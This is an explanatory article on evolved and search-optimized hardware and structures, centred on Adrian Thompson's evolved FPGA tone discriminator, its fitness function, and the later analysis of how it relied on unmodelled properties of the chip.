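# Evolved hardware and optimized engineering designs that exploit unmodelled physics and solver errors

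## Automatic design by search and the two ways to score a candidate

Methods of automatic design by search use a computer program to propose many candidate designs, score each one, and decide from the scores what to propose next. Sekanina, in *Evolutionary hardware design*, dates the first attempts to design electronic circuits this way to the early 1990s. Engineers also use these methods to shape antennas and load-bearing structures.

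The evaluator that scores a candidate consists of the test rig or simulator, its instruments, and the formula that turns a test into a number. No evaluator covers everything that matters about the finished object. Some winning circuits depended on unplanned effects, such as stray coupling between neighbouring parts of one particular chip or radio signals in the laboratory. Some winning structures appeared stiff only because of errors in the scoring program's calculations.

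### The search loop

Most evolved hardware comes from a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps a population of candidates, each written as a string of symbols. Gordon and Bentley describe the cycle in *On Evolvable Hardware*. The program tests every candidate, and a fitness function turns each result into the score that the search maximizes. The program then selects parents, favoring high scorers, and makes new strings by swapping sections between parents (crossover) and changing a few symbols at random (mutation). The offspring join the population and the cycle repeats.

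Sekanina gives a circuit small enough to follow by hand. It has three inputs, numbered 0 to 2, and six gates, numbered 3 to 8. Three integers describe each gate, two for the sources of its inputs and one for its function. Function code 0 means NOR, whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 0. Function code 1 means NAND, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1.

| Gate | First input from | Second input from | Function code |
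|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | input 1 | input 2 | 1 (NAND) |
| 4 | input 2 | input 2 | 0 (NOR) |
| 5 | input 1 | input 2 | 0 (NOR) |
| 6 | input 0 | gate 5 | 1 (NAND) |
| 7 | gate 3 | gate 6 | 0 (NOR) |
| 8 | input 0 | gate 7 | 1 (NAND) |

Two more integers pick the gates that supply the circuit's outputs, here 7 and 4. That makes twenty integers in all.

As an invented example, suppose the first output should be 1 only when all three inputs are 1, and the second should be the opposite of input 2. Three inputs have eight combinations, so the two outputs produce sixteen bits in total, and the score is the number of correct bits. The circuit's first output is currently stuck at 0, which is correct for seven of the eight combinations. Its second output is always correct, so the circuit scores 15.

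The program makes some mutated copies. A copy in which gate 5 becomes a NAND still scores 15. Another takes its second output from gate 3 instead of gate 4 and drops to 13. A third connects gate 6 to input 1 rather than to gate 5 and scores 16. This copy works, so it becomes the parent of the next generation. Sekanina's fitness function also adds a point for every unused gate, but only once all the output bits are right. The working copy uses four of its six gates, so its score rises to 18, and the search continues towards smaller circuits.

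The search worked without any explanation of why the last copy was better. Gordon and Bentley recommend treating the circuit as a black box in this way and judging what it does, not how it does it. The test in the example also covered every input combination, which is practical only for small circuits. Gordon and Bentley point out that testing every combination for a circuit with eighty inputs would take longer than the age of the universe, even at a million tests a second. The evaluator therefore has to test larger circuits on a sample of their possible inputs.

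Structural designers usually use gradients instead of random mutation. Topology optimization automatically chooses where to put material in a region, and a design may have many thousands of variables, one for the amount of material at each spot. The program calculates how the score would change if each variable went up a little, then adjusts all of them at once to improve the score. This is far more efficient than trying random changes, but in both methods the score alone determines where the search goes next.

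### Chips that software can rewire

A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip whose circuit can be configured after manufacture. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) describes the most common layout, in which routing channels connect an array of logic blocks. A block typically contains a look-up table and a flip-flop, which is a one-bit memory that updates on a clock tick.

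The look-up table is a stored truth table. With two inputs it needs four bits, one for each input combination. Loading 0001 makes the table behave as an AND gate, and loading 0111 makes it an OR gate. A table with *n* inputs needs 2ⁿ bits. Large FPGAs contain millions of these programmable elements, according to *Parallel Programming for FPGAs* (2018). Further bits set the routing, and the whole string of configuration bits is called the bitstream, as *ARIANNA* (2025) explains. This format suits a genetic algorithm very well, because the bitstream is already a string of symbols that describes a circuit, and loading it builds the circuit.

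The underlying hardware is analog, though. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes logic gates as high-gain arrangements of a few transistors. High gain means that a small change at the input produces a large change at the output, so the output voltage is usually at one of two extremes, which engineers read as 0 and 1. The voltage varies continuously between these extremes and takes time to change.

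Engineers can ignore the in-between only because they follow rules. One rule concerns voltage levels. For an inverter, a gate that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, MIT OpenCourseWare's *The digital abstraction* (2009) states it with four thresholds:

$$V_{in} \le V_{IL} \Rightarrow V_{out} \ge V_{OH}, \qquad V_{in} \ge V_{IH} \Rightarrow V_{out} \le V_{OL}$$

A low enough input must give a high enough output, and vice versa. Designers set the output thresholds further apart than the input thresholds, so that a signal can pick up some noise on its way to the next gate and still count as valid. The gate therefore has to amplify, because its output must change by more than its input as the input crosses the middle zone between the thresholds. For an input inside that zone, the output is not guaranteed and "can do anything", according to lecture slides from MIT (2023).

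The other rule, Gordon and Bentley explain, is that designers wait for the voltages to reach their extremes and for transient wobbles to die out before treating an output as a logical value. A clock usually enforces the wait. The manufacturer then guarantees the behaviour over a stated range of temperatures and supply voltages. Agarwal and Lang (2007) tell their students in *Circuits and Electronics* that, under these conditions, a logic designer does not have to care what is inside a gate.

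A bitstream can easily break the timing rule by routing a gate's output back to its own input with no clock in the loop, and the chip will accept the configuration. The result is an analogue circuit whose behaviour depends on delays of a few nanoseconds, temperature, and parasitic effects, which are unintended electrical properties such as stray capacitance or coupling through the power supply.

Unconstrained evolution is hardware evolution without the usual design rules, so the search can use interactions between parts that those rules exclude. Thompson used it to evolve a circuit that tells two audio tones apart. To design such a circuit on paper, a person would have to track coupled differential equations for every piece of metal, oxide and silicon. Nobody can do that, so people restrict how the parts may interact until the problem becomes tractable. Thompson argued that a search that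 measures real hardware does not need these restrictions, because it never solves the equations, and that they may only keep it away from good circuits. However, Gordon and Bentley credit the rules with also making a design portable, so that it works on other chips and at higher temperatures.

### What a simulator computes

A circuit simulator such as SPICE takes a list of components and connections, represents each transistor with a mathematical model, and solves the differential equations for the voltages and currents. It outputs waveforms, and an engineer can look up the voltage at any point in the circuit, which is seldom possible inside a real chip.

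The simulation leaves out anything that is missing from the list and the models. It treats the capacitance between two adjacent wires, the dip in the supply when a neighbouring gate switches, and the effect of a transmitter down the corridor as zero unless somebody enters them. Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, adds that the makers of these programs optimized the transistor models for the ways engineers normally connect transistors, and evolved circuits often connect them in other ways. A purely logical simulator leaves out even more, because it treats every gate as perfect.

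The finite element method does a similar job for solid bodies. Nobody can solve the equations of elasticity exactly for a bracket of arbitrary shape. The program therefore divides the bracket into small elements, often squares or cubes, and assumes that the movement inside each one follows a simple formula, given the movement of its corners. What remains is a large set of linear equations,

$$K u = F,$$

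where *F* lists the loads, *u* the unknown displacements of the corners, and *K* the stiffness of all the elements joined together. From *u* the program gets the stresses, and also the compliance, a measure of the work that the loads do on the structure. Lower compliance means a stiffer structure.

The basic linear finite-element model omits cracking, permanent bending, buckling and every load that the engineer did not list. Even when the physics is right, the solution can be wrong, because the simple formula inside each element may be too crude for the pattern of material around it. This error produces checkerboards, which are patterns of alternating solid and empty elements whose stiffness a coarse model overestimates. Smaller elements generally reduce the error, but they make each evaluation take longer to compute, which is a problem when a search needs thousands of evaluations.

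### Testing in software or in hardware

Hugo de Garis, an early researcher in the field, named the two ways of scoring a circuit. In extrinsic evolution, the program scores candidates in simulation, and only the winner is built. In intrinsic evolution, every candidate is implemented in real hardware, and instruments measure what it does.

Extrinsic evolution needs only a computer and software, and often there is no alternative. Gordon and Bentley describe a programmable chip, the GAL16V8, that fails after roughly 10,000 reprogrammings, so a population of fifty would wear one out in 200 generations. Researchers at the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Tsukuba therefore evolved circuits for it on a logic simulator. They also banned feedback so that no winning circuit could depend on how the simulator modelled gate timing. According to the 2004 paper *On the Practicality of Intrinsic Reconfiguration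 As a Fault Recovery Method*, most studies of evolved hardware relied on simulators.

However, Stoica's *Toward Evolvable Hardware Chips* called search in hardware both faster and more accurate than search on software models. The claim about speed holds for some tasks. Stoica's *Evolvable Hardware* gives the example of a converter that responds in 10 microseconds, where a simulation would take at least a second, or 100,000 times as long. Actual rigs fall well short of that. In *Evolutionary experiments with a fine-grained reconfigurable architecture*, Stoica, Keymeulen and colleagues tested 1,000 candidates in 8.25 seconds on four chips in parallel, or about 8 milliseconds each, with data acquisition as one bottleneck. They had working circuits within 20 to 30 generations, or three to four minutes of testing. Their simulated runs averaged around 20 minutes on a supercomputer, but the comparison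 is rough because the population sizes and run lengths differed.

A physical test also takes at least as long as the behaviour it measures. Thompson's tone circuit had to receive each tone for many cycles. Each test took five seconds, and the whole experiment took two to three weeks.

Stoica and colleagues ran a search in simulation and another on a chip, both for a circuit whose output current traces a bell curve as the input voltage rises. The chip had eight transistors joined by 24 electronic switches, which leak slightly even when they are off. The simulated search rediscovered the human design, along with some unusual variants that exploited the leakage. Apart from the human design, the simulated winners that the team tested did not work on the chip, although the paper's abstract says more mildly that a fraction of the simulated solutions proved valid. Circuits that evolved on the chip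 also failed to produce the curve when simulated in SPICE. Each search had found effects that were absent or different in the other evaluator.

Stoica and colleagues concluded that only evolution in hardware guarantees a valid solution. This seems right within limits. The circuits they evolved on a chip also worked on other chips from the same production lot, but a measurement only establishes that a circuit worked on the chip tested, in those conditions, for as long as the test lasted. Sekanina gives a similar guarantee for extrinsic evolution, that its results can always be reproduced in the simulator, but this doesn't guarantee that they will work outside it.

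Gordon and Bentley caution against drawing too sharp a line between scoring in simulation and scoring on real hardware. With enough effort a simulator could model any physical effect, and an experimenter can impose strict digital rules on real hardware. In practice few people simulate stray coupling across a whole chip, so such effects are available mainly to a search that runs on the chip itself.

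### Performance, score and error

Let *x* be a candidate design. Write *f(x)* for its true performance in intended use, *s(x)* for the score that the evaluator gives it, and *e(x)* for the error:

$$e(x) = s(x) - f(x)$$

Higher is better throughout, so for a quantity such as compliance the score is its negative. (Papers on genetic algorithms often use *f* for the fitness function. In this notation the fitness function produces *s*.)

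The search receives only the score *s* = *f* + *e*, where *f* is true performance and *e* is the error. If one design has a true performance of 80 and an error of 2, and another has a true performance of 60 and an error of 30, their scores are 82 and 90, and the search keeps the worse design. A candidate can therefore score higher either by performing better or by having a larger positive error. Strong selection among many candidates tends to favour positive errors, even when the errors average out to zero.

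In this definition, *f* depends on the intended use. A circuit that works on one chip at one temperature has no error if it will only be used there. If the same circuit must work in a thousand products, *f* drops, even though the circuit and its score have not changed. *f* has no definite value until somebody specifies the operating envelope, which is the range of devices and conditions in which the design must work. In intrinsic evolution, the error comes mostly from the difference between that envelope and the test conditions. Extrinsic evolution adds the model's inaccuracies, and engineers call the resulting difference between simulated and built performance the reality gap.

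A circuit that works only in the room where it evolved relies on real physical effects that may be absent in other rooms, whereas a structure that is stiff only in simulation relies on a calculation error and would not be stiff anywhere if built.

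## Evolving a tone discriminator on a real chip

Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, presented the tone experiment at a conference in 1996 and published it in 1997. According to Thompson, it was the first time anyone had evolved an FPGA configuration on the chip itself. The circuit had one input and one output. The input received a square wave, a voltage that jumps back and forth between low and high, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz. The output was supposed to go to 5 volts as soon as one of the tones was present, and to 0 volts for the other. (For ease of implementation, the actual frequencies were 1.042 and 10.416 kHz.)

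Thompson did not give the circuit a clock, which would have made the task easy by letting it count ticks during each cycle of the input. He also ruled out a resistor and capacitor outside the chip, which would have given the circuit something to time the input against. Each cell of the chip responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, so a cycle of the slower tone lasts around 200,000 times as long as a cell's response. The search had to arrange these cells into a circuit that worked on the much longer timescale of the tones, which many people thought was impossible.

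An earlier simulation had given some evidence that this could work. In *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995) simulated networks of 100 logic gates with delays of 1 to 5 nanoseconds and selected for a 1 kHz oscillation. The best of the initial random networks oscillated at 18 MHz. By generation 40 the best oscillated at about 4 kHz, and it was still improving when the team stopped because the simulation took too much computer time. The network reached this low frequency by beating, in which two trains of pulses at slightly different rates coincide only occasionally and the coincidences form a much slower rhythm. However, the output was a series of brief spikes rather than the square wave the team wanted, and the simulation modelled no analogue effects apart from time.

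### The chip and the search settings

Thompson used a pre-release version of the Xilinx XC6216, which has a 64 by 64 grid of cells, and confined the search to a 10 by 10 corner. Each cell is wired to its four neighbours. Its function unit can compute any logic function of two inputs, or use one input to choose between two others. On each side, the cell can send out either its own result or an unchanged signal from another side.

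Eighteen bits set all of this for one cell, so the candidate's genotype is a string of 1,800 bits for 100 cells. Thompson fixed the positions of the input and output beforehand and set the unused cells to constant values. All the connections inside the chip run one way, so no configuration can join two outputs and damage the chip. The program could therefore load any string, including a random one, without checking it first.

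The population began as fifty random strings. After testing them all, the program copied the best one unchanged into the next generation and filled the other 49 places with offspring. It selected parents by rank, so that the top string averaged twice as many offspring as the median one. It applied single-point crossover with probability 0.7, then flipped each bit with a small probability, which gave an average of 2.7 mutations per string.

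Thompson took the mutation rate from a theory of Inman Harvey's, along with a little experimentation. If mutations are too rare, the population stays where it is. If they are too common, it loses good designs faster than selection can restore them. For an idealised population without crossover, the limit is a mutation rate per bit of

$$m = \frac{\ln \sigma}{l},$$

where *l* is the length of the string and *σ* is the factor by which selection favours the best string over the average of the rest. Values of *σ* between 2 and 20 give roughly 0.7 to 3 mutations per string. Crossover and bits that have no effect on the circuit both raise the usable rate, so Thompson and colleagues recommended 1 to 5.

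At an average of 2.7 mutations per copy, only about one copy in fifteen escapes mutation, so keeping an unchanged copy of the best string was useful. It was also slightly risky, and Thompson and colleagues had themselves warned against relying on such a copy when tests are noisy, because the best candidate is then uncertain.

Two random strings of 1,800 bits differ in about 900 places, but the members of this population had already become much more alike before their scores began to rise. *Through the labyrinth evolution finds a way* (Harvey and Thompson, 1996) reports that the converged population still moved far from where it started, although textbook accounts of genetic algorithms treat such convergence as the end of useful search. Harvey and Thompson suggested that neutral mutations, which leave the score unchanged, may have been crucial. For example, if a circuit improves only when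 two particular bits are both 1, changing 00 to 01 doesn't raise the score, but it puts the improvement one mutation away instead of two.

### The fitness function and its repairs

Each test began with a chip reset, which cleared anything left from the previous candidate. The program then loaded the string, and a tone generator supplied ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, with no gaps between them. The program shuffled the order for every test. With a fixed order, a circuit could in principle have scored well by switching its output on a schedule, whatever the input.

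During each burst, an analogue integrator accumulated the output voltage, so its final reading was proportional to the average voltage over the half second. Write *i*ₜ for the reading after burst *t*, *S*₁ for the five 1 kHz bursts and *S*₁₀ for the five 10 kHz bursts. Thompson defined the score as

$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{10}\left|\; k_1\sum_{t \in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t \in S_{10}} i_t \;\right|, \qquad k_1 = \frac{1}{30730.746}, \quad k_2 = \frac{1}{30527.973}.$$

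Apart from the two constants, this is the gap between the average outputs for the two tones. The gap is largest when the output is a steady 5 volts for one tone and a steady 0 volts for the other. The absolute value means that either tone may produce the high output. Thompson allowed both because solutions are easier to find when there are more of them.

The score used an average of the output voltage because earlier experiments, which scored only whether the output was above or below the logic threshold, had failed. The search needs a path of very small improvements from random circuits to good ones. With an average, a circuit whose output is 2.6 volts for one tone and 2.5 for the other scores better than a circuit with no difference, even when both voltages are on the same side of the threshold.

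The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ correct a different flaw. A circuit that simply connects its input to its output should score zero, because its output is high half the time for both tones and the two averages should be equal. But the integrator's readings for square waves depended slightly on the frequency, so with both constants set to 1 these useless circuits received a small positive score. The search got stuck on them, and Thompson calls them an "inescapable local optimum", meaning a design that the search cannot improve by small changes. He found by experiment the constants that would bring such a circuit's score down to zero.

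The ratio of the constants implies that the integrator read about 0.66% higher for the 1 kHz copy than for the 10 kHz copy, which would give a plain wire about a third of one percent of a perfect circuit's score. Rank selection helps to explain why such a small error was enough. A candidate's number of offspring depends only on its rank, so a wire that narrowly beats 49 circuits with no ability gets as many offspring as a good circuit would. At the start of a search there are no good circuits, so even a tiny measurement error can decide the order.

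The repair seems to have introduced a reward for circuits stuck at 5 volts. Such a circuit gives equal readings for both tones, but the unequal constants turn these into a score of about 0.66% of perfect, twice what the wire scored before the repair. The best circuit in the first random population was stuck at 5 volts, and Thompson attributes its score, slightly above zero, to noise. Whatever the cause, the score did no lasting harm, because the search moved on to other circuits.

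Thompson started the famous run only after he had seen the search fail and changed the scoring in response. He notes that the run took none of his time, since he was busy with another project, but also that developing a suitable evaluation can be "a non-trivial task". Five thousand generations of fifty candidates come to 250,000 tests, which at five seconds each is about two weeks of continuous measurement. Nobody knows whether shorter tests would have been enough. They would have made the search faster but also added noise, which can hide the small improvements the search depends on.

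### How the output changed over the run

Thompson kept an oscilloscope on the output pin and photographed the behaviour of the best circuit at various points.

| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | constant 5 V | constant 5 V |
| 220 | copy of the input, with a fast ripple on the high parts | the same |
| 650 | high, with occasional low pulses | copy of the input |
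| 1,100 | almost perfectly steady at 5 V | copy of the input |
| 1,400 | mostly high, with a strange waveform | mostly low, with a strange waveform |
| 2,800 | low | high, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | steady 0 V, apart from rare spikes | steady 5 V, apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | steady 0 V | steady 5 V |

A copying circuit did appear by generation 220. A pure copy scored zero by then, so this circuit's rank must have come from the ripple or from noise. The first real progress came when the output stayed high during the slower tone instead of following it.

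By generation 1,100 the circuit's output averaged nearly 5 volts for one tone and about 2.5 for the other, about half the maximum gap. The output looked tidy, and a person would probably have kept the part that worked and fixed the rest. By generation 1,400 the tidy behaviour was gone. This is unsurprising because the fitness function has no term for neatness. A messy circuit that averages 4 volts for one tone and 1 volt for the other has a gap of 3 volts, so it scores higher than a tidy one with a gap of 2.5.

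Sometime before generation 2,800, the output for the slower tone also switched from high to low. Because the formula used an absolute value, both arrangements scored equally well. The last rare spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and another thousand generations made no visible difference. When Thompson switched the input from one tone to the other, the final circuit's output changed cleanly, with no delay that he could see.

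The photographs from the middle of the run show that the gates were not doing logic. The ripple at generation 220 was faster than the chip can switch between 0 and 1, so the voltage never completed a swing. It wobbled around a level slightly below the normal high, which can't be described in zeros and ones. Thompson writes that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would "seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The search had connected the gates without regard to the digital design rules and kept whatever raised the score.

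This is weaker evidence about the finished circuit. Its output looks perfectly digital, but only a steady 0 and a steady 5 volts earn the maximum score, so the output alone can't show what was happening inside. Thompson infers from the earlier waveforms that rich analogue activity was probably still going on there.

### The case for leaving out the design rules

Thompson deliberately left out the clock and put no limits on feedback. *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* argues for dropping such rules in a circuit's layout as well as its timing. Designers usually divide a circuit into modules so that each one can settle before it affects the others. A search that measures the real circuit doesn't need the circuit to match a digital model, so it needs neither the clock nor the modules.

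The same paper gives a hardware example, a controller that uses two sonars to keep a robot away from walls. In Thompson and colleagues' sketch, a conventional controller would time each echo, pass the numbers to a clocked logic circuit, and convert the results into motor pulses. They let the search set the clock frequency and choose which signals were clocked. After 35 generations the robot avoided walls well. One evolved controller they analysed used 32 bits of memory and three flip-flops, not counting the clock, and it took in the echoes and produced the motor pulses directly. It used a 9 Hz clock for some signals and left others unclocked, so a search that is free to drop a design rule may still keep it where it helps.

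Thompson and colleagues raise an objection, taken from Wagner, to doing without modules. Evolution itself may need a kind of modularity, because otherwise a mutation that improves one feature will tend to upset all the others. They answer that these features belong to the circuit's behaviour and need not correspond to separate blocks of wiring, but they admit that they could not settle the matter.

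They also acknowledge the drawback that their simulated oscillator depended on its particular gate delays. When they gave the gates new random delays, it did no better than a randomly generated network. They expected circuits evolved on real chips to depend similarly on details, and the tone circuit did lose some performance when Thompson moved it to another part of the chip.

In *Explorations in design space*, Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) hypothesize that designers using conventional methods work within constrained regions of the space of possible circuits and never consider most of it, and that evolution can reach some of the rest. Even if both hypotheses are true, the unexplored regions may not contain better circuits, and the paper claims only that they might.

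### Whether a person would need more silicon

Only 32 of the 100 cells in the final circuit contributed to its behaviour. Thompson had no rival design to compare it with, but he considers it reasonable to claim that a human designer would need significantly more silicon for the same task. He adds that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers".

A rough estimate suggests that the claim is plausible but uncertain. A designer without a clock could make one from a ring of three inverting cells. At just under 5 nanoseconds per cell, the ring would repeat about every 30 nanoseconds. The input stays high for about 48 microseconds in each cycle of the faster tone and 480 in each cycle of the slower one, so the circuit has to time an interval between the two. Counting 4,096 repeats takes about 123 microseconds and needs a counter with twelve stages. If each stage took two cells,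 the ring and the counter would use 27 cells. Resetting the counter and holding the answer would take more, probably bringing the total above 32, though a clever designer might close the gap. Each cell also contains a flip-flop, which Thompson's search did not use, and a designer allowed to use it might need only half as many cells for the counter.

A human designer competing with evolution does not have to work digitally either. Thompson himself cites Carver Mead, who designed analogue chips by hand around the natural behaviour of transistors.

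The small size is also curious because the fitness function did not reward it. Thompson suggests it may be a by-product of mutation. Searches like this one can drift towards circuits that most mutations leave unharmed, such as those in which fewer cells affect the output.

Counting cells also leaves out the range of conditions in which a circuit works. The evolved circuit only had to work in one corner of one chip, at the temperatures in the laboratory during those weeks. A conventional design may need some of its extra cells to work elsewhere on the chip, on other chips and at other temperatures.

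## Finding out what the evolved circuit depended on

The configuration bits gave Thompson a complete wiring diagram of the finished circuit, but signals looped back through many cells, and no part looked like a module with a distinct function. "I don't have the faintest idea how it works", he told the journalist Clive Davidson. He therefore disabled parts of the circuit and changed its surroundings to see what went wrong. Two years later he and Paul Layzell, a colleague at Sussex, traced most of the mechanism.

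### Tracing the wires and clamping the cells

Thompson began by removing from the diagram every cell and wire that was not on a path to the output. Some cells compute a function that ignores one of their inputs. He kept the signals arriving at those inputs, even though in theory they cannot matter, because nobody knew exactly how the cells behave in feedback loops without a clock. About half of the cells and wires remained.

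A cell with a path to the output could affect the circuit's behavior, but it might not. Thompson tested which cells mattered by clamping them, which means fixing a cell's output at a constant value and checking whether the circuit still works. A program wrote a 0 or a 1 into the cell's unused flip-flop, protected it against changes, and made the cell output that stored value instead of its computed result. Signals that only passed through the cell were not affected.

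The program picked a cell at random, clamped it to a random value and measured the circuit's fitness. It removed the clamp if performance dropped and left it in place otherwise. It repeated this until no more cells could be clamped without lowering performance.

These tests ran longer than the ones used during evolution, to catch very small losses, but they still missed some. Clamping a single cell in part of the top-left corner could do too little harm to detect above the measurement noise, but the damage was obvious once the program had clamped all the cells there. Suppose, hypothetically, that the noise hides any loss below 0.1% and that ten cells each contribute 0.05%. The program could accept all ten clamps one after another and lose 0.5%. Comparing each trial with the original unclamped circuit would limit the total loss, but it would attribute that loss to whichever cell was clamped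 last. Thompson ran the program several times and resolved the doubtful cases by hand, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes after each new clamp in case it had introduced a rare spike.

At the end, 32 cells could not be clamped without harming the circuit. A few of them, which Thompson shaded grey in his diagram, were missing from the pruned version because no path led from them to the output. Clamping these cells would have done no harm if cells affected each other only through the wires in the diagram.

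Some grey cells mattered more than others. Clamping a grey cell in the top-left corner introduced some unwanted pulses, or a small delay in the output's response to a change of tone. Clamping the one at the bottom right severely degraded the circuit. That clamp fixed only the cell's own computed result, which none of its neighbours used, and left the routes of the two active signals passing through the cell unchanged.

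Thompson concluded that the grey cells must influence the circuit by some means other than the normal connections, probably by affecting their immediate neighbours. He named the power-supply wiring and electromagnetic coupling as possible mechanisms but tested neither. The clamping results could not distinguish between them. Clamping replaces a cell's changing signal with a constant one and also changes the settings of some switches inside the cell. The resulting harm therefore shows that something about the cell's electrical state matters, but not that its signal was useful.

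### Warming and cooling the chip

Thompson next measured how the circuit responded to frequencies between and beyond the two tones. With the chip's case at 31.2 °C, the output was a steady 5 volts above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts below 1.6 kHz. In between, it flickered, spending more time at 0 volts as the frequency fell. Both tones were well outside this middle band, although the fitness function had scored the circuit only on those two.

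For the hot test he put a 60-watt light bulb near the chip, and for the cold test he opened all the laboratory windows on a cool, breezy evening. At 43.0 °C the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. At 23.5 °C the output for the 1 kHz tone jumped to 5 volts for a small fraction of the time. Heat had moved the middle band up in frequency to the higher tone, and cold had moved it down to the lower one.

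The case temperature had varied by about 5 degrees either way during the weeks of evolution, and the circuit worked perfectly over that 10-degree range. Thompson thought it unreasonable to expect more, since the circuit's only time reference was the natural behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature. Conventional microprocessors typically work from −20 to 80 °C, according to Davidson (1997) in *Creatures from primordial silicon*. He also points out that a circuit that needs a temperature controller is no longer a cheap, low-power device.

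The errors also gave a clue to the mechanism. A digital circuit usually behaves the same way as it warms up, then fails abruptly near its temperature limit. When this circuit was too hot or too cold, it still told high frequencies from low ones, but the dividing frequency shifted, so something in it was measuring time at a speed that depended on temperature.

### Moving the circuit

Chips of the same type differ slightly in their delays and capacitances, and so do different parts of one chip. To see how much this mattered, Thompson loaded the final population into another 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best in the original corner lost about 7% of its fitness.

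Under Thompson's scoring formula, a 7% loss would result if the output were at the wrong voltage for 7% of the time during one tone, or 3.5% of the time during both. The circuit could still tell the tones apart, but anyone using it to decode a signal would get frequent errors.

Another member of the same population scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new region with no further evolution, so the best circuit in the original corner was not the best in the new region. Thompson then let evolution continue in the new region, and performance was perfect again after 100 generations. When he moved this new population back to the old corner, the member that had been best in the new region also lost fitness, but another member worked perfectly.

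The circuit had therefore adapted to details of the silicon in its own region of the chip, but the population could adapt quickly to a different region. Thompson found this encouraging for his plan to score each candidate on about ten chips at once, under different conditions. Relocation was a fairly mild test, however, because both regions were on the same chip, with the same power supply and in the same room.

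Thompson and Layzell later reported that the circuit performed worse when they loaded it onto another chip of the same type that had not been used in the evolution. They did not say how much worse.

### Methods for analysing a circuit that nobody designed

Engineers normally explain a system by dividing it into parts and saying what each part does. Thompson and Layzell warned that an evolved circuit may not divide up this way. They also noted that a working circuit's input and output mostly reflect the specification, so an analyst has to look at internal signals or test the circuit under unusual conditions.

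Observing a signal inside a chip requires an extra connection to an outside pin, which adds an electrical load that can disturb the circuit or stop it from working. Thompson and Layzell therefore combined several indirect methods. They simulated the circuit, rebuilt it from other components, monitored its power consumption, and studied its ancestors from earlier in the run. They also suggested comparing slightly different circuits from the same population, and using a radio receiver to pick up emissions from rapidly changing signals.

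The researchers had a practical reason to analyse the circuit. Some simple systems behave normally for a long time and then suddenly change with no outside cause. A search that tests each candidate for five seconds would not detect this. If analysis can rule out such a change, the circuit is more useful, even if part of its mechanism is still unknown.

### A circuit that is still during the pulse

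Even in the middle band, the output flickered between fully high and fully low rather than drifting through intermediate voltages. Thompson and Layzell therefore provisionally assumed that every cell was acting as an ordinary logic gate. They redrew the circuit as a logic diagram with three parts, which they labelled A, B and C.

Parts A and B contained several feedback loops without a clock, but in many of their gates one input could make the other irrelevant. For example, an OR gate with a 1 at one input outputs 1 whatever the other input is. Whenever the input tone was in the high half of its cycle, a cascade of such gates broke every loop in A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds, all the gates in both parts had settled at fixed values, where they stayed until the input fell.

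Part C was built around a multiplexer, a switch that passes on one of two inputs. While part B was settled, the multiplexer selected its own output, which returned to it unchanged about 9 nanoseconds later. This loop could therefore hold a 0 or a 1, and it supplied the whole circuit's output.

Thompson and Layzell then tested the circuit with single pulses instead of continuous tones. After one short pulse the output went high, and further short pulses kept it high. One long pulse switched it back to low. The length of the gaps between pulses made no difference, as long as each gap lasted at least 200 nanoseconds. The finished circuit could give the right answer after a single cycle, even though every test burst during evolution had contained hundreds.

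Its behaviour over a single cycle of the input ran as follows:

1. The input rises. Parts A and B settle within about 20 nanoseconds, and part C holds the previous answer.
2. The input stays high for about 50 microseconds if the tone is 10 kHz, or about 500 microseconds if it is 1 kHz. The whole circuit is still.
3. The input falls, and part A begins to oscillate. The pattern of its oscillation depends on how long the pulse lasted.
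4. Parts B and C use the difference in the first 100 nanoseconds of that oscillation to set the output, which reaches the right level within 200 nanoseconds of the fall.
5. Part A may go on oscillating, but part C holds the output steady until the next pulse has ended.

The second step is hard to explain because the circuit had to distinguish pulses that lasted thousands of times longer than it took to settle, and none of its gates was active during them. In 1997 Thompson had told Davidson that the feedback loops probably produced delayed copies of the signal, which then interfered with the original. But no copies could have been travelling around the loops during a pulse if the loops were inactive.

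Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and checked it in several ways. Chips of this type draw most of their power when voltages change, and during a pulse the power consumption fell back to its resting level. They also routed many of the internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time. Some of these connections upset the circuit, but they observed at least one signal from every feedback loop while the circuit was still working, and saw no activity during a pulse. Glitches might still have been circulating that were too brief to reach the pin, so they designed a small detector from two spare cells, based on a flip-flop that a passing glitch would trip, and it detected none in any of the loops.

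The connections used to look for activity could have suppressed it, and the detector could have missed a weak glitch. But a glitch would have to be strong to keep circulating for tens of microseconds, and the power measurements depended on neither the connections nor the detector. Together, the checks are good evidence that the circuit was not counting or sustaining any other activity during the pulse.

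### Looking for the timer

If no gate was active during the pulse, something else had to store the pulse's length. Thompson and Layzell simulated the circuit in PSPICE, a commercial circuit simulator, with a wide range of delays and parasitic capacitances. The simulated circuit settled within a few tens of nanoseconds, as the real one did, but it never distinguished long pulses from short ones.

They then built the circuit out of separate multiplexer chips, imitating the way the FPGA makes its gates and roughly matching the relative delays. This version also failed. The two failures suggest that the logic and approximate delays are not enough to make the circuit work, and that its timing depends on some other property of the original chip. The failures don't show which property, because a board of separate chips differs from a single piece of silicon in many ways.

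Thompson and Layzell found a better clue in the history of the run, when they went back to the first circuit that had responded to frequency. Its output was low during a pulse and then oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on how long the pulse had been. Its immediate predecessor had always oscillated at the lower frequency. Yet the two circuits had identical logic diagrams. The mutations between them had changed things such as the source of an input that a cell's function ignored.

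So the circuit first became able to tell the tones apart through a change that made no difference to its logic. This also supports Thompson's cautious decision to keep the ignored inputs when he pruned the diagram. It is further evidence against circulating glitches, because the mutations had not changed the feedback loops.

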